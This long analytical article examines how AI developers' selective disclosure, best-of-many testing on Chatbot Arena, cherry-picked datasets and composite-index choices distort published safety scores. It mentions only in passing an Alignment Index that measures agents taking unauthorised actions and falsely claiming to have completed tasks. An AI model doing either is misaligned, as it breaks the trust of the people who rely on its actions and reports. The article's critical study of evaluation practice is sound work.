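The five companies that left had scored above average, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) average 21.5. These changes account for about two thirds of the 17-point fall. The calculation uses scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. The paper also gives 43 and 28 in places, but only the higher scores produce the average of 40.69.

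The other six points or so are hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues derived 36 more from old ones, often making them stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. Measuring how much of the fall comes from harder questions would require rescoring the 2024 models on the new list.

The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, and the team searched for their information itself. Mistral lost 37 points, more than half of the nine companies' combined net loss. The seven companies that wrote a report both times lost only one to three points on average, although IBM gained 31 and Meta lost 29.

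Scores differ greatly depending on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and those that left it to the team averaged 25. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as the terms of use: 4.6 points against 3.5. The companies that declined to write a report seem somewhat less open, but their scores are also low partly because outsiders can find so little.

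Some companies have started disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Mistral's entry changed from a model with open weights to a closed one. These are good grounds for criticising those companies, but the averages are poor evidence that developers in general are disclosing less.

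The rise from 37 to 58 needs similar caution. For the 2023 edition, the team gathered public information. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, which the companies used to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This information was real, but companies published it because the team asked. The set of companies also changed. The ten developers in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) included Stability AI, Cohere, Inflection and the BigScience project, none of which the team scored in 2025.

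Even the gap between developers' scores for capabilities and risks depends on how the questions are worded. In 2023, developers earned 62% of the available points for capabilities and 24% for risks. In 2025, they earned 40% and 32%. The gap narrowed mainly because the questions about capabilities got harder. The team had added a capability indicator on how far a model's training data overlaps with its tests, which no company satisfies.

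### What outside researchers add

Much of the public evidence comes from people who don't work for the developer. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored coverage of seven subjects, including bias, sensitive content, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, while third parties' averaged 2.64.

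This comparison has its own selection effect, which probably exaggerates the difference. The team found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper found by searching for bias could hardly get a 0 for it. The team included a developer's release report whether or not it mentioned bias. The audit also leaves out joint reports with evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, because these cover dangers like biological weapons that fall outside the seven subjects. Some developers may report more fully on those dangers.

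Reporting on environmental cost has clearly declined. Its average score fell from 2.25 for the four models in the data from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 models from the same quarter of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear. Its average score for the third quarter was 1.5 in 2022, 0.23 in 2024 and 1.09 in 2025. Following one company over time gives firmer evidence of a decline. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

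Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another, discussing environmental impact, said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

Outside researchers can't supply every result that developers leave unpublished. They can test a released model for bias, but they need figures from the developer to estimate the energy used to train it. They also concentrate on popular models, so less popular ones may get little scrutiny from anyone.

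### Who decides what outside testers can publish

Developers also commission outside organisations to test models before release. These testers may get access that nobody else has. OpenAI, for example, gives some a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The testers' agreement with the company determines what they can publish. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its summer 2026 AI Safety Index until early June, and the appendix contains the companies' own answers.

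| Company | Arrangement for outside testers' findings |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testers may publish freely on the released model but need approval to publish pre-release results. OpenAI has the final say over its system card. |
| Google DeepMind | The company publishes its own summary and has the final say over its model card. |
| Anthropic | Testers may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Anthropic also publishes its own summary. |
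| Meta | The company named its testers but left the question about publication blank. |
| Z.ai | The company commissioned no outside tests before release. |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | These companies did not answer the survey. |

OpenAI shows testers its summaries before publication so that they can check the facts. This should catch false statements, but testers can't require OpenAI to add a finding it left out. They can repeat their work on the released model and publish the results without approval, but by then customers are already using the model. The arrangement does not always suppress criticism. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published its work on an OpenAI model and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

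The institute's questionnaire also offered a stricter option, in which the company promises in advance to publish an independently written report without redactions. None of the three companies that described their arrangements chose it.

Companies have become more open about who does the testing. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that neither Google nor Meta named the outside organisations it paid to evaluate risks. Both named several in the 2026 survey.

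A published result may also come from testing a slightly different model from the one on sale. Google DeepMind said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and didn't mention them in the model card's summary. (The survey also lists this answer under OpenAI, presumably by mistake.) Google pointed to its full safety reports for more detail, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. Yet elsewhere in the survey it cited the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as describing the tests on its "last release of a new model". A company can therefore decide which models need a full report by choosing which ones to classify as new.

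### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have long studied when sellers benefit from withholding information. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that withholding can fail because buyers take a seller's silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose three developers have scored 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test. Buyers know the three scores but not which developer got which. If all three stay silent, buyers expect 60 from each, so the developer with 90 publishes. Buyers then expect 45 from the other two, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. Buyers can now infer that the last developer scored 30, so they know every score even though no law required developers to publish.

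This works only if every developer has a result, publishing is free, and nobody can lie. Buyers must also notice when a developer publishes nothing and draw the right conclusion.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), showed what happens if some sellers have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. Suppose there are now 100 developers. Scores of 90, 60 and 30 are equally common, but only 60 developers have run the test. The 20 with a score of 30 keep quiet, and so do the 40 without a result, from whom buyers expect the average of 60. The best estimate for a silent developer is therefore

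(20 × 30 + 40 × 60) / 60 = 50

Developers with a 60 still publish, since 60 is better than 50. Those with a 30 gain 20 points by hiding among the untested. The more developers run the test, the less they gain:

| Share of developers with a result | Best estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 30% | 56 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 90% | 37.5 |
| 100% | 30 |

In this example the published scores average 75, although the true average is 60. Anyone who builds a dashboard from them will overrate the field by 15 points, even if every score is correct.

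Some developers can also stay silent when every developer has a result but publishing has a drawback, such as legal risk. In the example with three developers, suppose each considers this drawback as bad as a 20-point drop in buyers' estimate of its score. The developer with 90 still publishes. The developer with 60 stays silent because publishing would raise buyers' estimate by only 15 points, from 45 to 60. The developer with 30 also stays silent.

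### Which theory fits AI safety reports?

In 2025, only four of 13 companies published their risk results at release. This does not fit well with the simple theory of Grossman and Milgrom, under which nearly all would publish them.

Dye's explanation fits some companies, which really have no result to publish, as Z.ai's answer about outside testing shows. Readers often can't tell these cases from concealment. For instance, METR did not directly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. According to OpenAI's survey answer, METR had early access but chose not to run an evaluation because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Without that answer, a reader might suspect that OpenAI had kept METR out or hidden a bad result.

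For the largest companies, this explanation is less convincing. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would restrict a model or not release it. A company with thresholds presumably measures whether its models reach them. Yet at least three of the seven published no qualifying risk results at release. Readers had good reason to believe that those results existed, so the companies couldn't pass as ones that hadn't tested their models. Either publishing the results had serious drawbacks for them, or too few readers thought worse of them for not publishing.

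Some evidence suggests that leaving safety information out of a model card does little to reduce downloads. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and 376 of the cards had fields specifically about safety. But the number of safety-related keywords in a card explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. Keyword counts are a crude measure, since a card can use the word "harmful" many times without reporting any results. People also choose models for their size, speed and price, which could hide a modest preference for good documentation. Still, if omitting safety information greatly reduced downloads, the effect would probably have shown up in the data.

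Customers who ask for information may get more of it. In the 2025 Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about training data and risks because they take on some of the risk. This is weak evidence, since the first group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. But the gap is what the theory predicts if some buyers pay attention and others don't.

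Omitting a result also conceals more in some areas than in others. A developer that omits its HarmBench score conceals little, because anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it, as Kaiyom and colleagues did. But only the developer and the testers it invites can test a closed model without its safeguards, so readers cannot replace a missing result from those tests.

### The reasons for withholding results

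Security is one legitimate reason for developers to withhold some results. Detailed findings about how a model could help with a weapon, or how testers got past its safeguards, might help an attacker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some testers, including government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private. Google withheld technical details from the Transparency Index, saying they could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models.

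Security is a good reason to keep prompts and methods private, but a weaker reason to hide that a test took place or roughly how it came out. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index describe how they protect their models from theft, which is also a sensitive subject. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, and both cite security when they withhold other information.

Developers also distrust many of the tests. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias depends so much on context that no real evaluations for it exist. Bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, which gives this view some support. A company that rejects a test as invalid before running it isn't reporting selectively, but a company can give the same reason for withholding a bad score, and readers can't tell which happened. A lack of valid tests also can't explain the decline in environmental reporting,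 since several developers published those figures until 2023.

Cost is an obstacle for small developers. An interviewee from a non-profit said that it lacked the staff to evaluate social impacts, and one company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because its team was too busy. This excuse is less convincing from the richest companies. IBM estimates that it spent $10 million on its Granite model, a small sum by the industry's standards, yet it scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, so writing the reports can't have been prohibitively expensive. IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing information, since rivals could learn little from a small model for business customers, and such a model probably poses fewer dangers.

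The remaining reason is that bad results can harm the company that publishes them. Wan and colleagues note that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits from customers. One for-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, if they directly affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

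## How much does reporting the best of many results raise a score?

A developer can report every test and still select results by running the same test on several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The published score is genuine, but it will usually be too good, even if all the versions are equally safe.

Reporting the best of many results raises a score because every test score is partly luck. Another sample of prompts, or another run, would have produced a slightly different number. Lucky and unlucky scores cancel out in an average, but the best of several scores tends to be a lucky one.

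### Ten equally safe checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. Each gives a harmful answer to 5% of prompts, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 200 prompts. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points.

If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors better than the true value. The best checkpoint should therefore show a failure rate of about 2.6%, which makes it look almost twice as safe as it is.

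| Checkpoints tested | Expected best, in standard errors from the truth | Best failure rate, normal approximation | Best failure rate, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The normal approximation exaggerates the effect a little, because a failure count can't fall below zero. The last column uses the binomial distribution, which describes such counts exactly. It also gives a 73% chance that at least one of the ten checkpoints will show a failure rate of 3% or less.

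A common approximation for the expected maximum of N normal draws is √(2 ln N) standard deviations. It is much too high for small N (2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten draws), but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. Going from ten checkpoints to 100 raises the expected maximum only from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations, so a developer gets most of the benefit from the first few tries.

Larger tests reduce the effect. With 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, the best of ten would score about 4.2%. Using the same 200 prompts for every checkpoint also reduces it, because an easy set of prompts then improves every checkpoint's score and the scores differ less. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would score about 3.3%. A critic could also make the results look worse by reporting the worst of the ten, which would score about 7.4% without either change.

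### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. It may still be the right choice, but the person choosing should expect less from it than the estimate.

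Their correction is to move each estimate towards the average of the group, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected score = group average + w × (observed score − group average)

w = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of the noise)

If the options are all equally good, w is 0 and every corrected score equals the average. If the test has no noise, w is 1 and the scores stay as they are.

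Suppose the ten checkpoints do differ, with true failure rates that average 5% and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.54 points, so w is 1 / (1 + 2.4), or about 0.3. The best checkpoint will have a measured failure rate of about 2.2%, and its corrected rate is 5 − 0.3 × 2.8, or about 4.2%. By this estimate, the checkpoint is better than average, but about 2 points of its 2.8-point lead are luck.

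Shrinkage can also change which option looks best when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one checkpoint fails on 1 of 50 prompts (2%) and another fails on 30 of 1,000 (3%). Under the same assumptions about the group, the corrected rates are about 4.7% and 3.6%, so the second checkpoint is the better choice.

The developer can estimate the variance of the true scores by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of all ten observed scores. With only ten scores, this estimate is rough. A reader who sees only the winning score can't make the estimate, and may not know that there were nine others.

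### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers privately testing many versions of a model comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The ranking measures which answers people prefer rather than how safe they are, so a model that gives pleasant but dangerous advice could do well.

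The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

The site then converts β into a score on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, leaving ties aside.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. The team found that some developers tested several unreleased variants under code names, and that only the variants they chose to release received public scores.

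The site removed private contests from its public data, so the team collected its own data. From January to March 2025 it sampled around 150 contests a day and prompted the models to name their developer. On the main leaderboard, 27 private models named Meta, ten named Google and seven named Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The team found no private models from academic laboratories.

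Models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of the site's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and a few variants were attributed to Meta based on only one or two answers. But other variants gave the same answer dozens of times, so the broad finding that Meta tested many variants seems solid. The three months also came just before Meta released Llama 4, when the company had the most reason to test.

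Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they showed that developers could pick the best of many results, but not how much any developer gained by doing so. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one developer tested 27 private variants before one of its public models took second place.

### The assumption that selection breaks

The Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the results behind each model's rating are representative of how it performs. Each private variant may meet this condition, since visitors vote without knowing which model is which. The problem arises when the developer sees all the ratings and publishes the highest. The leaderboard then displays the maximum of several estimates as if it were a single estimate.

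Singh and colleagues prove that this maximum is too high on average whenever scores vary at all. If one variant has a chance F(x) of scoring x or less, the best of N independent variants has a chance F(x)^N of doing so, because all N must score x or less. Wherever F(x) lies between 0 and 1, F(x)^N is smaller than F(x), so the best variant is more likely than a single variant to score above x. For example, if each of two variants has a 50% chance of exceeding a score, the better one has a 75% chance of exceeding it.

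The team tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The team then submitted two different release candidates of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap. It gives the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, and correctly attributes the difference to statistical noise. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average. But the objection to selective disclosure still stands, because a developer can exploit this noise by submitting a model twice and keeping the better score.

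### How many points is selection worth?

The two sides published very different estimates of the gain, mostly because they assumed different things about the variants.

| Calculation | Assumption | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 10 variants of differing quality | about 100 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 20 variants of differing quality | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, appendix | 50 identical variants, 3,000 votes each | 17.7 |
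| LMArena | 50 tests, 3,000 votes | about 11 |

The first two rows describe the same simulation, and they can't both be right. The simulation draws each variant's true score from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200 and picks the highest, so the gain depends on the spread of that distribution. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 variants implies about 27. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note making the same case, objects that the simulation doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model.

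The last two rows are close once Singh and colleagues' multiplier is corrected. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 347 / √3000, or 6.3 points. They multiplied this by √(2 ln 50), which is too high for 50 variants. The correct multiplier of 2.25 gives a gain of about 14 points, compared with LMArena's 11. A model with a 14-point lead wins 52% of votes, but the experiment with identical copies shows that such a lead can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

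LMArena also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The arithmetic of shrinkage supports much of this. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example. The highest observed score will be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters prefer, and only about 4 are luck. The simulation behind the first two rows has no voting noise, so the chosen variant's score is its true score.

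Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias, which treats two complaints as one. The first is that the published score is too high, which is a small problem once a model has thousands of votes. The second is that some developers get many chances to find what voters like while others get one, and more votes don't fix this. A developer whose models are weaker on average can still rank higher if it tests 20 variants and a rival tests one.

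The result may also be a model that suits the site better than it suits users. Before the dispute, Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick. The site's operators said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operators then added the version that the public could download.

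### Prompts, votes and retired models

Private tests also give developers data. When Singh and colleagues ran three private variants instead of one, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download.)

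LMArena disputed Singh and colleagues' claim that open models received only 8.8%, and put the figure at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The 8.8% covers only models with fully open licences, and adding the open-weight models from Singh and colleagues' count raises it to 38.6%.

To measure how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a model with different shares of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model, and the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same two copies scored 66.5% and 65.9%, so the training seems to have taught the model Arena's style and little else. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. ArenaHard ranks models much as the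 voters do, but that agreement may not hold for a model trained on the site's prompts.

The operators' choice of which models to keep can also change the ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as silently retired because those models averaged ten contests or fewer over seven weeks in spring 2025. The official list of retired models had 47 names. In a simulation with four models, where the kind of prompt changed gradually, retiring one model halfway through changed how the other three ranked relative to it. The retired model's score still reflected the old prompts, so comparing it with the others was no longer fair.

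### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It also said it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025. It promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear.

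Its main concession was that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the luck in a score because the developer hasn't selected on them, but they do so only gradually if the old votes still count. A model that gained 14 points from luck over 3,000 votes would still have about 8 of them after 2,000 more.

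Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), as updated on 30 April, extends the "preliminary" label to the score of any model first tested anonymously, until the model receives enough votes after its release. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or block the score.

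Developers may still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw any variant they like. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban retracting scores and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. In its *FAQ*, Arena describes the practice as a benefit because companies would otherwise compare their variants out of public view. That is a reasonable argument for private testing, but it doesn't explain why the losing scores must stay private after the release.

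### Picking the datasets instead of the run

A developer with only one model and one run can still select from many results by choosing which tests to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can improve the apparent performance of forecasting methods, which predict quantities such as sales or traffic. They ran 13 methods on 13 datasets. For each method, they then searched for the small group of datasets that made it look best.

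| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could come in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 6 | not given here | 10 of 13 |

Papers in this field typically use four datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13, so the search gives each method many chances to rank well. The methods Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a favourable choice of five datasets could put either of them first. Roque and colleagues estimate that reporting six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

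These numbers describe what a determined person could do, not how often researchers do it. Selection also has limits. With four datasets, seven of the 13 methods could not come first under any choice, and three could not reach the top three.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selecting datasets can make a deliberately bad method look good. The method deletes the first quarter of every data series before comparing them, for no reason. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets that the researchers picked for the purpose, but across the whole archive it was plainly a bad idea. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not tell whether the researchers had chosen the datasets before or after seeing the scores.

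Choosing which tests to report can mislead even when each test is large enough to have almost no noise, because models have different strengths. Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% on each of 12 safety tests with 200 prompts each. Its four best results will average about 3.4%. The average of four tests chosen without regard to their results has a standard error of only about 0.8 points, so the selected average would look like strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

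### The same opportunity in safety testing

Developers have the opportunity to publish their luckiest safety results, though votes on a preference leaderboard can't show whether they do. According to Singh and colleagues, developers commonly finish training with several candidate models that perform about equally well overall. Choosing the one with the best safety score is sensible, since it is probably a little safer than the others. The developer misleads readers only if it publishes the score it used to make the choice. Testing the chosen model once more, on new prompts, would remove the bias.

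Arena launched an Alignment Index for AI agents on 8 October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. If developers can try several variants on such an index and publish one, the statistics of the maximum apply to it as well.

Selection can be most misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on 200 prompts each, and each checkpoint fails on 1% of prompts. A single checkpoint has a 13% chance of getting through without a failure, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will, and the developer could then truthfully publish a perfect score.

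## How does combining tests into one number change a safety ranking?

Even when developers publish every result, whoever builds a composite index must put the scores on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, choose a formula to combine them and decide how to handle missing scores. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats these as separate decisions that each need justification.

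The appendix to the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index shows how much these decisions matter. It lists scores for eight companies' models on four safety benchmarks, along with the components of each score, so anyone can recombine them under other rules.

### Putting scores on a common scale

One of the four benchmarks is AIR-Bench 2024, which measures how often a model appropriately refuses 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Another is the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, but lower is safer. The two scores need a common scale and direction before they can be averaged.

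The simplest method is to reverse the Risk Index and divide it by 100. A common alternative, called min–max normalisation, places each model between the worst and the best in the group:

normalised score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

A third method expresses each score as a z-score, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

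Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.86 on AIR-Bench, where higher is better, and 34.8 on the Risk Index, where lower is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 and 42.3. Each model is ahead on one benchmark, so which has the better average depends partly on how the scores are normalised.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the Risk Index and divide by 100 | 0.756 | 0.754 | Claude, barely |
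| z-scores, all eight models | 1.10 | 0.95 | Claude |
| Min–max, all eight models | 0.93 | 0.88 | Claude |
| Min–max, without Mistral's model | 0.76 | 0.82 | GPT |

The last row differs because Mistral Large 3 scored only 0.40 on AIR-Bench, while the next-worst models scored 0.77, so removing it shrinks the range of scores. GPT-5.5's lead of 0.07 covers 13% of the AIR-Bench range with Mistral's model included and 41% without it. Claude's lead on the Risk Index grows less, from 22% of the range to 30%. As a result, Claude and GPT-5.5 swap first and second place, even though their own scores haven't changed.

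Fixed end points avoid this problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, now measures every country's life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, regardless of other countries' results. But someone has to choose the end points, even when they are 0 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 on AIR-Bench counts as much as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second nearly eliminates the model's failures.

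### Equal weights and unequal influence

Most builders then take a weighted average:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights w add up to 1

The Center for AI Safety gives its six tests equal weight, but a test on which all models score about the same has little effect on the ranking. The eight models' scores range only from 52.0 to 66.1 on Machiavelli, a test of deception in text-based games, but from 42.3 to 100 on the virology test, which checks whether a model refuses hazardous expert questions.

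As a result, first place depends largely on the virology test. Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points on the index, and about 7 of those points come from virology. Without that test, the averages would be 33.3 and 33.9, close to a tie.

Virology arguably deserves a heavy weight, since a mistake there could do far more damage than a lie in a game. But a builder who believes this should choose the weight based on severity or exposure, rather than let the spread of the scores determine it. Normalising with z-scores would give the six tests equal spread but also magnify the small differences on Machiavelli, some of which may be noise.

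### Letting strong scores offset weak ones

Three formulas for combining scores differ in how much they allow one good result to make up for a bad one.

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

With an arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain on one test fully offsets a ten-point loss on another. The OECD handbook gives an example of two countries rated on four indicators, where one scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although life in the two countries must be very different. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

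Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme calculated its Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of scores for health, education and income, so a country could make up for poor health with high income at a constant rate. The programme switched to a geometric mean that year for this reason. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get 0.70 under the old formula, the same as a country with 0.7 on everything. Under the new formula, the first country would get 0.62.

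AI companies can benefit in the same way when high scores in some areas make up for low scores in others. In a scoring sheet for a 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) rated how well companies identify risks. Meta came first of five with 33%, despite scoring 13% on covering known risks and 0% on searching for unknown ones. Those two parts carried 60% of the weight, so Meta must have scored about 70% on the rest. That put it ahead of Anthropic (28%) and OpenAI (27%), which both did better on known risks.

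A geometric mean falls to zero if any one score is zero, and the ranking it produces can depend on whether the builder counts successes or failures. Suppose Model E passes 99% of one test and 80% of another, while Model F passes 90% of both. F looks safer by the geometric mean of the pass rates, which is 89% for E and 90% for F, but E looks safer by the geometric mean of the failure rates, which is 4.5% for E and 10% for F. An arithmetic mean puts F slightly ahead either way.

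Scoring a model by its lowest test result prevents good results from offsetting bad ones, but it discards every other result. The minimum is also sensitive to bad luck, just as the highest score among ten checkpoints is sensitive to good luck. A model that takes 20 tests will probably have a lower minimum than an equally safe model that takes five.

The right formula for combining safety tests depends partly on how the harm comes about. Someone trying to misuse a model can look for the area where it is weakest, so the lowest test score is a reasonable guide to that danger. For ordinary users, who don't search for weaknesses, an average weighted by exposure comes closer to the harm they experience.

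### A zero on the bias test

Missing results can matter more than the formula used to combine the scores, as in the HELM Safety scores in the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 0.87, tied with xAI's Grok 4.3 for fourth place. Gemini scores 0.87 on HarmBench, 0.93 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, 0.75 on XSTest and 0.00 on the bias test BBQ.

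The mean of those five numbers is 0.70. The published 0.87 is the mean of the four nonzero numbers, and the grading sheet contains no explanation for leaving out the zero.

The next table shows each model's score under four rules, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Published mean | Zero counted | BBQ dropped for every model | Lowest single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 (1) | 0.98 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.94 (joint 1) |
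| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 (2) | 0.97 (2) | 0.98 (2) | 0.94 (joint 1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 (3) | 0.96 (3) | 0.96 (3) | 0.94 (joint 1) |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 (joint 4) | 0.87 (4) | 0.94 (4) | 0.63 (4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 (joint 4) | 0.70 (7) | 0.87 (6) | 0.00 (8) |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 (6) | 0.81 (5) | 0.77 (8) | 0.46 (6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 (7) | 0.80 (6) | 0.89 (5) | 0.49 (5) |
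| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 (8) | 0.67 (8) | 0.81 (7) | 0.14 (7) |

The same three models lead under every rule, so the formula matters little to a reader who only wants to know which models did best. Nearly all the other models change rank depending on the rule. GLM 5.1 has a perfect score on BBQ and a poor one on XSTest, so it falls from sixth to last when BBQ is excluded for every model. The geometric mean puts Gemini last and leaves the other seven in the same order as the arithmetic mean.

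The zero probably doesn't reflect the model's true performance. According to Stanford AIMS's page *BBQ*, the version of the test on HELM's leaderboard has 999 multiple-choice questions. Kaiyom and colleagues explain that each has three options, one of them "I don't know". A model that guessed would get about 333 right, while a model whose score rounds to 0.00 got at most four. Even a badly biased model should do better, because the text contains the answer to half of the questions. Kaiyom and colleagues score BBQ by exact match, so a model that gave the right answer within a sentence might fail every question.

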